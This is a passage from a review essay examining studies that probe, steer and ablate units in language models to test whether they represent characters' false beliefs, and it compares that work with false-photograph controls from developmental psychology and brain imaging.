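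The directions add to the doubt. Pushing away from "true for the oracle" raised false-belief accuracy by 16 points, though the labels behind that direction have nothing to do with Noor's perspective. The joint direction corresponds to the last row of the first table, where the statement names the old state and Noor does not see the swap, so it may partly be a direction for "did not see". The protagonist direction, which comes from the only labels that require combining the two cues, made no difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger oracle signal overpowers it. Alternatively, the model may not use those heads when it answers.

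In a repeat of the experiment on DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, a model of similar size, the joint direction raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74% but lowered true-belief accuracy from 73% to 63%. The share of stories the model got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%.

### Transfer to other questions and stories

Two other BigToM tasks help test the idea of a negated-verb cue. In Forward Action, the question is what Noor will do next. In Backward Belief, the story doesn't state whether she saw the swap, but the reader can infer it from her action. If she opens the fridge again and reaches for the oat milk, she must know about the swap.

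Zhu and colleagues applied the joint direction from the original task to Forward Action and Backward Belief. In Forward Action, Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40%, and its true-belief accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. In Backward Belief, false-belief accuracy rose from 22% to 38%, but true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 73%, which lowered the average of the two from 56.5% to 55.5%. The direction has an effect even without a clause about seeing, but in Backward Belief the effect looks like a preference for old states.

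They also tested the direction on ToMi, a collection of very different stories. In one, Evelyn leaves the cellar before Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope, and the reader has to work out that she missed the move. The BigToM direction raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy on ToMi from 63.8% to 71.0%, compared with 63.3% for a random direction. Accuracy over all questions rose by only 1.9 points. A probe's accuracy on one collection predicted its accuracy on the other, with a correlation of 0.86 across attention heads. These results make it unlikely that the probes and the direction rely on BigToM's wording. They could still be responding to missed events, which ToMi's false-belief stories also contain.

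Another analysis measured how strongly each word of a story affects the joint direction. The most influential words described the character's desire and first action, the event, and whether the character noticed it. A reader needs those facts to work out the belief, but a proxy built from the event and the seeing clause would depend on many of the same words.

### Twelve models and a control with permuted labels

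*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer et al., 2024) extended the probing to 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It probed the full activation vector after each layer instead of single heads.

Probes could read the oracle label in every model. Accuracy reached 95% even in the smallest Pythia model and approached 100% within the first few layers of most models, which fits the suspicion that a simple cue predicts the label. The protagonist label became readable only in the middle layers. Accuracy reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and about 60% in Pythia-12B, and only the Llama-2-13B result is above what a linear probe could get from separate cues. Training as a chat assistant improved accuracy on the protagonist label by up to 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, but made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter version.

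A probe trained on vectors with thousands of coordinates can fit accidental patterns in its training data. To check for this, Bortoletto and colleagues used a control task, following a 2019 proposal by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. They shuffled the protagonist labels across the items, then trained and tested new probes on the shuffled data, and these probes performed at chance. Probes trained on the real labels were much more accurate for the Llama-2 models, but for Pythia their accuracy was too low to differ clearly from the control.

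They conclude that the probes capture structured belief representations "rather than spurious correlations", but the control can't rule out spurious correlations. It is the selectivity test from the first section and has the same weakness. A probe that relied on the match between a negated verb and the tone of the statement would also pass, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with that match too.

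Shuffling the labels is meant to test the probe's capacity to fit labels that have no pattern, but accuracy on unseen items doesn't measure this. Random labels contain nothing that carries over to new items, so a probe that had memorised its whole training set should still score about 50% on unseen ones. Detecting memorisation requires measuring accuracy on the training items, or giving recurring items the same random label throughout.

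A second control reduced the number of coordinates. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations vary most, and kept only the first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000. They recovered most of the original accuracy from a small number of these components, even though a Llama-2-70B activation has 8,192 coordinates. This makes overfitting a poor explanation for the results. It doesn't rule out story features as an explanation, since a feature that distinguishes one half of the stories from the other could easily be among the main sources of variation.

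Bortoletto and colleagues also noticed that protagonist probes in early layers scored below 50%, and that Zhu and colleagues' code had replaced such values with 50%. They attribute the low scores to overfitting, and found that much shorter training brought them back to chance in one model. But overfitting alone should produce accuracy near 50%, not systematic errors. One possible cause is that the two versions of a story were divided between the training and test sets. In an early layer, "almond milk" gives nearly the same activation whether or not Noor saw the swap, but the labels are opposite, so a probe that had memorised one version would get the other wrong. If this happened, the accuracies in later layers also need checking, with all versions of a story kept in the same set.

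### Four changes to the prompt

A model that represents Noor's belief should still do so after small changes to the text around the statement. Bortoletto and colleagues tried four:

- They put ten random tokens before the statement.
- They added a second statement from an unrelated story, such as "The water valve is closed."
- They began the statement with "In the end", to make clear which moment it refers to.
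- They stated Noor's initial belief in the story, before the swap.

Stating the initial belief raised the accuracy of the protagonist probes. The other three changes generally lowered it, including "In the end", which was expected to help. Oracle probes stayed accurate, at around 95% even with the unrelated statement.

The researchers conclude that representations of others' beliefs are brittle. There is a milder explanation for the effect of the unrelated statement. In their example, this statement is about a water valve and comes last, so the model may not have carried its judgement about Noor as far as the final token, where the activation is taken. But the oracle label survived in the same conditions, so information about her perspective does seem more fragile than information about the world.

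Stating the initial belief helps, but the reason is unclear. It may make the belief easier to represent, but it also adds a sentence to the story that nearly repeats one of the two statements, and a probe could use that repetition.

### Steering with the difference between right and wrong answers

For their own steering experiment, Bortoletto and colleagues used contrastive activation addition. The method needs no probe. For each story and question p, they took a correct completion c⁺ and an incorrect one c⁻, and averaged the difference between the activations at layer ℓ:

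v_ℓ = (1/N) Σ [a_ℓ(p, c⁺) − a_ℓ(p, c⁻)]

They then added a multiple of v_ℓ at every token that the model generated after the prompt.

The labels give this vector an advantage over the joint-probe direction. Suppose an activation is roughly a₀ + m·u + s·v + ms·q, where m and s are ±1, u is the direction for which state the completion names, v is the direction for whether the character saw the change, and q is the direction for the combination of the two. The correct completion has m = s and the incorrect one has m = −s, so the v terms cancel and the difference is 2s·u + 2q. If true-belief and false-belief stories are equally common, the u term averages to zero, leaving 2q. A balanced vector therefore encodes neither a preference for old states nor whether the character missed the change.

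This steering method worked much better than the head-by-head method. With a single strength and layer, it raised Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy from 84% to 97% on true-belief questions and from 56% to 94% on false-belief questions. A preference for old states can't explain both gains, because it would lower accuracy on one of the two question types. After steering, the model's answers depended more on what Noor had seen.

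The researchers then applied vectors from Forward Belief to the other two tasks. The percentages below are for stories that a model got right in both versions, before and after steering:

| Model | Forward Belief | Forward Action | Backward Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 35 → 66 | 37 → 55 | 33 → 59 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 47 → 91 | 38 → 54 | 31 → 87 |
| Llama-2-70B | 78 → 95 | 48 → 73 | 32 → 83 |
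| Llama-2-70B-chat | 56 → 89 | 52 → 60 | 52 → 80 |

The gains in Backward Belief are the best steering evidence for a representation of belief, since the story doesn't state whether the character saw the change. In all four models, however, these gains are larger than those in Forward Action. Backward Belief shares its question and answer options with the task that supplied the vectors, while Forward Action uses different ones. Some of the transfer may therefore depend on the wording of the answers.

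The vector q could also be a direction for "this answer is correct" rather than for belief specifically, because the completion that fits the character's belief is always the correct answer in the contrastive data. Steering raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy on true-belief questions from 52% to 85%, but those questions can be answered from the facts of the story alone. A general improvement in answering two-option questions would explain that rise at least as well as better tracking of Noor's beliefs.

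Even this may be too generous to the weakest models. Without steering, Pythia-12B scored 44% on true-belief questions, on false-belief questions and on both together, in all three tasks. Steering with the head-by-head method raised all nine scores to 54%. The two versions of each story have opposite correct answers, so getting exactly the same stories right in both suggests that the model picked the same option letter nearly every time, and that steering made it switch letters.

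The reported gains are probably somewhat too high because choosing the best of many settings favours lucky ones, though luck would not explain a rise from 56% to 94%. The steering strength and layer also often differ between columns of the results, even for the same model and task. For Llama-2-7B on Forward Belief, the true-belief figure comes from layer 11 and the false-belief figure from layer 31, so no single steered model achieved both.

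### Is the effect confined to belief?

To show that steering specifically changes how a model represents beliefs, researchers also need to show what it leaves unchanged. Zhu and colleagues ran Mistral on four general benchmarks with the joint direction added. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 57.5% to 57.7%, and its scores on grammar, paraphrase and question-answering tests rose by about a point or less. The steering therefore did not harm the model's general performance. But none of those benchmarks resembles Noor's story, where the model could answer with either an old or a new value, so they would not reveal a preference for outdated values.

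Bortoletto and colleagues used a BigToM control in which the event changes nothing relevant, for example when a musician starts playing while Noor works. They report that steering improved accuracy for all 12 models. However, for every model, the accuracies before and after steering, the steering strengths and the layers are identical to those for the ordinary true-belief questions. Two separate tests are very unlikely to match this closely, so the table probably repeats the true-belief results. Even a real result from this control would still be about a question of what Noor believes.

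Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, looked at what else changes inside a steered model. They made a contrastive vector for Gemma-3-4B from 752 BigToM examples, half true-belief and half false-belief, and tested it on 1,000 false-belief items. Steering raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and a vector that merely made the model choose "a" more often would also move accuracy towards 50%. Steering seems to have done slightly more than that, because it corrected 217 of the 675 wrong answers (32%) and reversed 75 of the 325 right ones (23%), while random answering would change both groups at the same rate. They don't report using a separate set of stories for testing, and they give no results for a random vector or for true-belief items.

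Chulo and Joshi also trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions", such as questioning an assumption or perceiving an emotion, and counted the layers in which each probe was active. Steering increased the count for emotion perception by 1.73 layers and reduced the count for questioning by 1.24. (The abstract gives these changes as 2.23 and 0.78.) They conclude that emotional processing mediates the improvement.

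The measurements don't show that the emotion-related change causes the improvement. If w is a linear probe's weights and the experimenter adds a steering vector v, scaled by α, to an activation h, the probe's score becomes w·h + αw·v. The second term is the same for every story. A higher emotion score may therefore only mean that the steering vector and the emotion probe point in partly similar directions, and a random vector might also overlap with some of the 45 probes. To show mediation, the experimenter would have to block the emotion-related change and see whether the improvement disappears. The result is still a reason to doubt that the vector is purely about belief.

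Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, use "steering" to mean changing a model's weights instead of adding a fixed direction. They give a dialogue to one copy of the model and pass the activations from one of its layers to a second copy, which answers questions about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. They then train small additions to the first copy's early layers until the second copy answers correctly.

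The method improved negotiation dialogues. With Llama-3-8B, human judges' scores for reasoning about mental states rose from 0.165 to 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores for coherence also rose, from 0.430 to 0.580, so the benefit was not limited to mental states. Because the training combines beliefs with desires and intentions, the result doesn't isolate what a belief representation contributes.

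Li and colleagues also report that information about mental states is concentrated in the first few layers, whereas the protagonist probes worked best in the middle layers. The two findings may not conflict, because activations from the first layers are still close to the text. The second copy may recover the dialogue from them and do the reasoning itself. Consistent with this, its accuracy with those activations was often close to that of the unmodified model.

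What none of these studies reports is a test of the same steering on other questions about the same stories. Noor's coworker made the swap, so he knows that the pitcher contains almond milk. In the version where Noor doesn't see it, the possible explanations predict different changes:

| Question | Correct answer | Steering favours old states | Steering favours correct answers | Steering affects only belief attribution |
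|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does Noor think is in the pitcher? | oat | more "oat" | more "oat" | more "oat" |
| What is in the pitcher? | almond | more "oat" | more "almond" | no change |
| What does the coworker think is in it? | almond | more "oat" | more "almond" | no change, or more "almond" |

The published experiments mostly address the first question, for which all three explanations predict the same result. Testing the second would require stories hard enough that the unsteered model makes mistakes, since otherwise there is no room for "almond" to increase. A vector made from correct and incorrect answers to ordinary comprehension questions would also be a useful comparison. If it improved false-belief answers as much as the belief vector, the improvement would not be evidence of a representation specific to belief.

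## Photographs, signs and other controls without a mind

The probing and steering experiments above compare one belief with another, so even with perfect controls for unseen events and wording, they could not show whether the units respond to beliefs in particular or to any representation that differs from reality. Psychologists faced the same problem with young children and addressed it by replacing the mistaken character with an out-of-date photograph. Neuroscientists later used this comparison between beliefs and photographs to find brain regions involved in thinking about beliefs, and in 2025 researchers began using it to select units in language models.

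### The false-photograph task

Children usually start to pass false-belief tasks around age four. A common explanation was that younger children don't yet understand how minds work. Zaitchik (1990) pointed out that, if this were right, they should have no trouble with a representation that isn't mental. In her task, someone takes an instant photograph of a scene, and the scene changes while the picture develops. The child can't see the front of the photograph and has to say what it shows.

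Young children found photographs no easier than false beliefs. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues combine two of Zaitchik's experiments. Three-year-olds were right about the photograph 31% of the time and about the false belief 41% of the time. Four-year-olds were right 61% and 84% of the time, respectively.

*Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* quotes a matched pair of stories that Aichhorn and colleagues wrote for adults. In the belief story, Julia sees an ice cream van go towards the lake but doesn't see it turn off to the town hall, and the reader has to say where she will look for it. In the photograph story, Julia takes a picture of the van in front of a pond, and the van moves to the market place while somebody develops the picture. The reader has to say where the van is in the picture.

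| Feature | Belief story | Photograph story |
|---|---|---|
| The van changes place | yes | yes |
| The correct answer is the earlier location | yes | yes |
| The real location is a tempting wrong answer | yes | yes |
| A person appears | Julia | Julia |
| The story contains a negated verb of seeing | yes | no |
| Someone has to be mistaken | yes | no |
| The question is about | what Julia will do | what a picture shows |
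| The representation concerns | the present | the moment of the picture |

Suppose we measure a unit's average response to many such stories, and that different influences on the unit simply add up. The features in the first three rows affect both averages equally, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other. What remains is roughly

belief average − photograph average = m + p + q

where m is the unit's response to a mental state, p is its response to people and what they do, and q is its response to a representation that is wrong about the present. A unit that responds to any conflict between two locations will not stand out, which is the advantage of this control.

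The same subtraction also hides any mechanism that a model uses to store both beliefs and photographs, because that mechanism is equally active in both stories and cancels out. Finding units that respond more to belief stories therefore doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. Those units may only encode that the story is about a mind, or about a person.

### Equal scores on the two tasks

If false beliefs and outdated photographs are difficult for the same reason, the same children should fail both tasks. Perner and colleagues tested this with a doll that changes into a dress of another colour, either after a friend has seen her or after someone has taken her picture. Of 66 children, 37 answered the belief question correctly and 33 the photograph question. If the two abilities were unrelated, we would expect 37 × 33 / 66 = 18.5 children to get both right. In fact, 21 did, and the correlation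 of 0.15 was not statistically significant. However, each child answered only one question per task, so lucky guesses could have hidden a stronger relationship.

In another experiment, the researchers drew a doll with a bicycle printed on his T-shirt, turned the drawing face down and changed the print on the doll. Only 53% of 17 very young children could say what was on the T-shirt in the picture. This rose to 94% when the experimenter pointed to the back of the drawing and made sure the children looked at it while answering. Directing children's attention to a mistaken person did not similarly help them with false beliefs. Perner and colleagues conclude that children confuse the picture with the real scene when they hear the photograph question, whereas the false-belief task requires them to understand that someone can misrepresent reality.

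This experiment also had a control in which the old value remained on an object that wasn't a picture of anything. Curly's friend Blondy received the same T-shirt print as Curly, whose print then changed. Without any pointing, 94% of the children knew what was still on Blondy's T-shirt. This control would also be useful for language models, because a unit that registers only that an old value survives somewhere should respond to the T-shirt as it does to a photograph or a belief.

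These results suggest that comparing a model's accuracy on the two kinds of story can't show whether it uses one mechanism or two. A model with equal accuracy on both could still succeed or fail on each for a different reason, and a difference in accuracy may arise because one kind of question is harder to understand, so the mechanism has to be examined inside the model.

### How brain imaging used the contrast

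Early imaging studies compared stories about false beliefs with stories about true beliefs. The temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the ear, responded strongly to both. Some researchers concluded that it had no special role in understanding minds, but Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) argue in *People thinking about thinking people* that a region that handles beliefs should respond to both, because a reader of a true-belief story is also thinking about a belief.

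Their argument also applies to the units that Jamali and colleagues selected for responding differently to true and false beliefs. This criterion would have excluded a unit that was equally active whenever a character believed something, true or false, even though such a unit might be closer to what we mean by a unit for beliefs.

Saxe and Kanwisher scanned 25 adults as they read stories of about 36 words. Some stories described an action based on a false belief, and others required an inference about a hidden physical process, such as water boiling away overnight. In 22 of them, part of the temporo-parietal junction was more active during the belief stories. The same area also responded more to stories about ordinary human actions that involved no false belief than to descriptions of objects.

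Those comparisons differed in whether the story contained a person and in whether it contained a false representation. A second experiment separated the two with several new kinds of story:

- **False beliefs.** John tells Emily that his Ford is a Porsche, and she believes him.
- **False photographs.** Someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows it down before the film is developed.
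- **Desires.** Susie's parents hope to hold her birthday party outdoors.
- **Physical descriptions of people.** Emily was always the tallest child in her class.
- **Descriptions of objects.** One story describes the solar system.

Emily is wrong because John lied to her, not because she missed an event, so this story avoids the proxy that accompanied false belief in all three printed stories from Jamali and colleagues. Half of the questions after the belief and photograph stories were about reality, which stopped participants from always choosing the outdated answer.

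Seven people took part in both experiments. In the region identified for each of them in the first experiment, the signal rose by an average of 1.6% during false-belief stories and 0.7% during false-photograph stories, compared with looking at a fixation point. The participants took longer to answer questions about photographs (2.8 seconds against 2.6), so difficulty probably doesn't explain the stronger response to belief stories. In the 14 people who read all five kinds of story, the region responded more to desires than to physical descriptions of people, and it responded no more to physical descriptions of people than to descriptions of objects.

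Saxe and Kanwisher measured a response of 0.7% to photographs, less than half the region's response to beliefs. Their claim that the region does not respond to false representations in non-social stories therefore seems too strong, and the result is better described as a preference for belief stories.

Saxe and Powell (2006), in *It's the Thought That Counts*, asked whether the preference was for thoughts or for anything about a person. They used the belief–photograph contrast to find the relevant regions in each of 12 adults, then measured those regions' responses to stories about a person's appearance, bodily sensations or thoughts. In one sensation story, Sheila has skipped breakfast and is starving, while in one thought story, Rob finds that his dog has run across the street and guesses that its leash came untied.

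This procedure is called a functional localizer. The researcher selects a region with one set of data and tests it with another, so that noise in the first set does not bias the result.

In the right temporo-parietal junction, the signal changed by −0.16% for appearance, 0.09% for sensations and 0.61% for thoughts. The left junction and the posterior cingulate, a region near the midline, also responded more to thoughts than to appearance or sensations. Sheila's hunger is a private inner state, so these regions do not respond to every inner state. Many of the thoughts were probably true, like Rob's guess, so a belief need not be false for the regions to respond.

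The localizer had also picked out parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Those areas were less consistent across people, and Saxe and Powell needed a looser threshold to find them. The areas did not respond significantly more to thoughts than to sensations or appearance. Saxe and Powell suggest that these areas have a broader role in social cognition.

The belief–photograph contrast had therefore selected some regions that respond more strongly to thoughts and others that apparently respond to people more generally. The researchers needed the follow-up stories to tell them apart. In terms of the equation above, the contrast finds anything with a large enough m, p or q, and the follow-up stories separate m from p.

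Brain imaging studies still commonly use the contrast to find a network, but *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* notes that the usual set of stories has not been validated as a measure of a person's ability to reason about false beliefs.

### Is an old photograph false?

After the van moves, a photograph of it by the pond is outdated but still correctly shows where the van was when Julia took the picture. Julia's belief that the van is at the lake, however, is wrong about where it is now. Perner, Leekam and colleagues base their objection to the photograph task on this distinction. A reader can answer the photograph question by remembering the past, but has to keep track of two conflicting accounts of the present to understand Julia's mistake.

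A false-sign story is a closer match. Suppose a signpost at the park entrance shows where the ice cream van is today. The van moves from the lake to the town hall, but nobody turns the sign. Like Julia, the sign misrepresents the van's present location, but it has no mind. If a brain region or a unit responds as strongly to the sign as to Julia's belief, its stronger response to beliefs than to photographs may reflect misrepresentation in general.

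The distinction affects how we interpret studies of autism. Children with autism often fail false-belief tasks but pass the photograph task. In *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, Saxe (2006) accepts that typical children could perform similarly on the two tasks because they have a general understanding of representation, but calls the autism results the clearest evidence that there is something specific to beliefs. In *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, Perner and Leekam (2008) say this conclusion rests on the assumption that the tasks have the same structure and differ only in whether the representation is mental. That assumption is wrong if the belief is false but the photograph is only outdated.

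Reviews of the imaging work on signs emphasise different parts of it. Young (2010) cites research by Perner and others as evidence that the temporo-parietal junction responds more to stories about mental states than to false or outdated signs, maps and photographs. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a meta-analysis, cites work by Perner's group that links the same areas to both mental and non-mental perspectives. Both descriptions could be true of a region that responds most to beliefs, less to false signs and least to photographs. Some of its preference for beliefs over photographs would then come from q and some from m or p.

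Another dispute is whether the right temporo-parietal junction also handles attention. Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, denies that the region is used only for attributing beliefs. Triantafyllou, Brown and colleagues, in *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction are selective for theory of mind*, respond that one part is selective for theory of mind and a distinct part for attention drawn by outside events. Brain scans average over many neurons, which makes adjacent areas hard to separate. Researchers can avoid this problem in a language model because they can read each unit exactly, but a single unit can still respond to several unrelated things.

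Those who think beliefs are special can also point to how quickly adults answer. In *Evidence for a Weak but Reliable Processing Advantage for False Beliefs*, Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2023) showed people a video in which a woman puts a gift in a drawer, photographs it and leaves. A man then takes it out and either puts it back or moves it to another drawer. Participants learned only after the video, from an icon, whether to answer according to the woman's belief, the photograph or the gift's actual location.

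This is a much closer match than Julia's two stories, because the events are identical and only the question differs. The same design would work equally well for language models. Over four experiments with 136 people in total, participants took an average of 1,035 milliseconds to answer questions about false beliefs and 1,098 to answer questions about outdated photographs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 23 to 103 milliseconds, but in one of the four experiments there was almost no difference. When the gift had not moved, the averages were 936 and 931 milliseconds.

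Samuel and colleagues take this as consistent with specialised processes for false beliefs, but they can't rule out practice as the explanation. Most people have spent far more time thinking about what others believe than about what is in an old photograph. A language model could have a similar bias if its training text describes mistaken people far more often than outdated pictures. Familiarity would then explain better performance on belief stories without a separate mechanism.

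### A localizer for language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the brain localizers on language models. Their main experiment was about language, not beliefs. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the invented words, and removed them. In Mistral-7B, removing the top 1% reduced accuracy on a grammar test from 80% to 33%, while removing randomly chosen units left it at 79%. The effect was clear in all ten models they tested this way.

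They then looked for theory-of-mind units with 10 false-belief stories and 10 false-photograph stories from the standard brain localizer. The procedure was as follows:

1. Give the model each story with the original participants' instructions, a true-or-false question and the answer.
2. Record every unit at the output of every layer, and average its values over all the tokens of the text.
3. Compare the 10 belief averages with the 10 photograph averages, using Welch's t-test.
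4. Select the 1% of units with the largest preference for belief stories. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, this was 1,310 units.
5. Remove those units and test the model on 620 questions from ToMi, the collection described earlier, of which 231 involved false beliefs.
6. Repeat the test with three random sets of the same number of units, and average the results.

The printed examples are not a close match. In the belief story, the Garcia family leaves a tied game because of the rain, expecting it to be postponed, but the rain stops and the game ends 5–3. The question is whether they arrive home believing the score is 5–3. In the photograph story, books from the early 1900s record a country's economic success, then a plague and a depression follow. The question is whether novels from that time portray the country as wealthy.

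There is no photograph in that second story, and its books are outdated but not false, since they correctly describe the period when they were written. The stories also differ in topic, in whether they follow particular people, and in whether the question contains the word "believing". Imaging researchers know their stories differ in these ways, and use further experiments to find out what a selected region responds to.

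Averaging over the whole text makes these differences more important. The models process text from left to right, so activations early in the Garcia story can't depend on the final score, which comes later, but they still count towards the average. A unit that responds to "family" would be active long before anyone in the story was mistaken, and the test could select it as a theory-of-mind unit.

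There are also only 10 stories of each kind, so about 1% of units with no real difference in response between the two kinds would have a t-value above roughly 2.55. Since the procedure always takes the top 1%, it would return 1,310 units from Mistral-7B-Instruct even if none of them consistently responded more strongly to belief stories. We can tell whether the selection found anything only by removing the units and looking at the effect.

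### What removing the units did

AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialised theory-of-mind units in four of ten models. The first four models in the table show this pattern most clearly, and the last two show how much the others could differ from it. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers from the intact model, after removing the selected units, and after removing random units, in that order.

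| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 81 / 65 / 77 | 75 / 75 / 68 | 78 / 70 / 73 |
| Mistral-7B | 79 / 64 / 70 | 66 / 62 / 68 | 73 / 63 / 69 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 64 / 49 / 60 | 68 / 70 / 58 | 66 / 60 / 59 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 79 / 63 / 73 | 66 / 66 / 64 | 72 / 64 / 68 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 51 / 18 / 18 | 86 / 98 / 97 | 69 / 58 / 57 |
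| Qwen2.5-3B | 82 / 77 / 47 | 59 / 57 / 60 | 71 / 67 / 53 |

In the first four models, removing the selected units reduced false-belief accuracy by 14 to 16 points, while removing random units reduced it by 4 to 10. If the selected units had been chosen by chance, we wouldn't expect removing them to consistently reduce accuracy more than removing random ones.

But, as in the steering experiments, part of the change could come from a simple shift in preference, here towards naming the object's current location. Such a shift can be large. In Phi-3.5-Mini, removing either set of units reduced false-belief accuracy from 51% to 18% and raised true-belief accuracy to 97% or 98%. Removing the random units had nearly the same effect, even though they had no connection with belief.

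The average of the two accuracies is less sensitive to this preference. For LLaMA-2-13B, it was 60% after removing the selected units and 59% after removing random ones. Removing the selected units changed which questions the model got wrong, but did no more damage overall. The differences for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma were 3 and 4 points, which is modest for a test with a few hundred questions of each kind. Mistral provides the strongest evidence for specialised units, with a difference of 6 points. Removing 2% of its units increased the difference to 10 points (56% against 67%), but the whole loss was on false-belief questions. Accuracy on true-belief questions rose from 66% to 72%, so part of the effect may again be a stronger preference for the current location.

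In Qwen2.5-3B, removing random units did much more damage than removing the selected ones. Three of the models missing from the table, LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Falcon-7B, averaged between 48% and 52% before the researchers removed anything. Guessing would give 50%, so these models had little ability that the removal could damage.

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their results vary between models. They list among the limitations that they used only one benchmark and only small models (none above 13 billion parameters). In the later test by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, units selected with the same type of contrast mattered no more than random ones, which is further reason for caution.

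### Belief content or passages about people?

Even if the result for Mistral is real and some of its selected units help it answer false-belief questions, that would not show that the units represent what a character believes.

The localizer selects units that are more active in belief stories than in photograph stories, whatever the belief is, so it can miss units that represent a belief's content. A unit that distinguished "she thinks it's in the box" from "she thinks it's in the basket" might be high in some belief stories and low in others. Its average over the belief stories could then equal its average over the photograph stories, and the localizer would not select it.

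The localizer also selects units that are more active whenever a text mentions a person. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) examines Gemma-2-2B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret. One feature responds to descriptions of public figures involved in events, and another to possessive pronouns such as "his" and "their". Both would probably be more active in a story about a family than in one about a country's economy. A unit that carried such features could pass the localizer without responding to beliefs.

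Removing it could also make the answers less accurate. Answering a ToMi question requires tracking who was in the room when somebody moved an object. If the model loses information about people, it may no longer track that Evelyn left and may answer as if she knows where the belt is, which would look like a loss of belief representation.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their language units further with new sentences, scrambled sentences, sentences made of invented words and scrambled invented words, and found a pattern like the one in the brain's language areas. They report no similar test for the theory-of-mind units. The stories that Saxe and Powell used would suit such a test, since units that respond to people in general should be about as active for Maria's braided hair as for Rob's guess about the leash.

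They also didn't test the models on photograph questions after removing the units, which would have been the most direct test of specificity. If a model could still answer questions about what an outdated photograph shows but no longer about what Evelyn thinks, that would be evidence that the units are specific to beliefs or people. If it failed on both, the units would have a more general function, even though they respond more strongly to belief stories. For now, the experiment shows that some models contain units that respond more strongly to passages about people and their beliefs, and that a few of these models do worse on false-belief questions without them.

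Existing materials would need some revision for this purpose. *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (2023) adapts 16 photograph stories from the same localizer. Examples involve a traffic camera, an architect's photocopy and a voice recorder in an empty laboratory. Some questions are about what a record shows and others are about reality, such as whether visitors can still see a cliff carving that has crumbled, so a researcher would have to analyse the two types separately. Saxe and Kanwisher published one of the stories, about a photograph of an apple, in 2003, so models may have seen it in training.

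A brief search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found no others that gave language models false-photograph stories and examined the models' units, and none that used false signs. Steele and colleagues compare models' internal representations of beliefs with those of paintings and films, but they look for shared subspaces instead of selecting units by average activity. The false-sign comparison, which would distinguish misrepresentation from merely being out of date, appears to be untested in language models.

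## How a model retrieves what a character saw

Removing units or adding a direction can change a model's answer without revealing how the model reached it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the whole process, from the sentence in which a character acts to the word the model gives as that character's belief. Most of the process looks like ordinary retrieval, in which the model labels items by their order and later uses the labels to find them. The step that handles who can see whom is more plausibly specific to reasoning about minds, but researchers understand it least.

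### The CausalToM stories

Tracing a mechanism requires pairs of stories that differ in a single element, which BigToM often can't provide. For example, a story about a flood that follows the opening of a gate stops making sense if the gate stays shut. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of very simple stories with two characters, two containers and two contents. In one, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Some versions add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his.

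| Question | No mention of who can see whom | Bob can observe Carla |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob believe the bottle contains? | beer | beer |
| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | unknown | coffee |
| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | coffee | coffee |
| What does Carla believe the bottle contains? | unknown | unknown |

The prompt also states that a character forms a belief only by performing an action or being able to observe it, and instructs the model to answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. The model therefore doesn't have to work out that seeing leads to believing.

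Nobody in these stories has a false belief, because the contents of the containers never change. In the earlier notation, b either equals w or is missing. When Bob has a belief about the bottle, "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" and "What does the bottle contain?" have the same answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) points out that this line of research, including the lookback study, concerns static states, and that nobody had examined changes of state mechanistically outside toy models. Sean's mistake about his book depends on a change of state.

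Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models, and three scored above 80% both with and without statements about visibility: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The team did its most detailed work on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, using stories whose questions the model answered correctly.

### Ordering identifiers and lookbacks

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer in four steps:

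1. **Labelling.** The activations at "Bob", "bottle" and "beer" each carry a label meaning "first of its kind", and those at "Carla", "cup" and "coffee" carry one meaning "second of its kind". These labels are ordering identifiers, a term from earlier work by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui. They don't depend on the word itself, so "tea" would get the same label as "coffee" in the same place.
2. **Binding.** Attention copies the character's and container's identifiers to the token for the contents. The activation at "coffee" now carries "second character, second container" as well as "second contents".
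3. **Finding the right contents.** The question mentions Carla and the cup, so attention copies their identifiers to the last token of the prompt. They match the pair stored at "coffee", and attention brings back the identifier "second contents".
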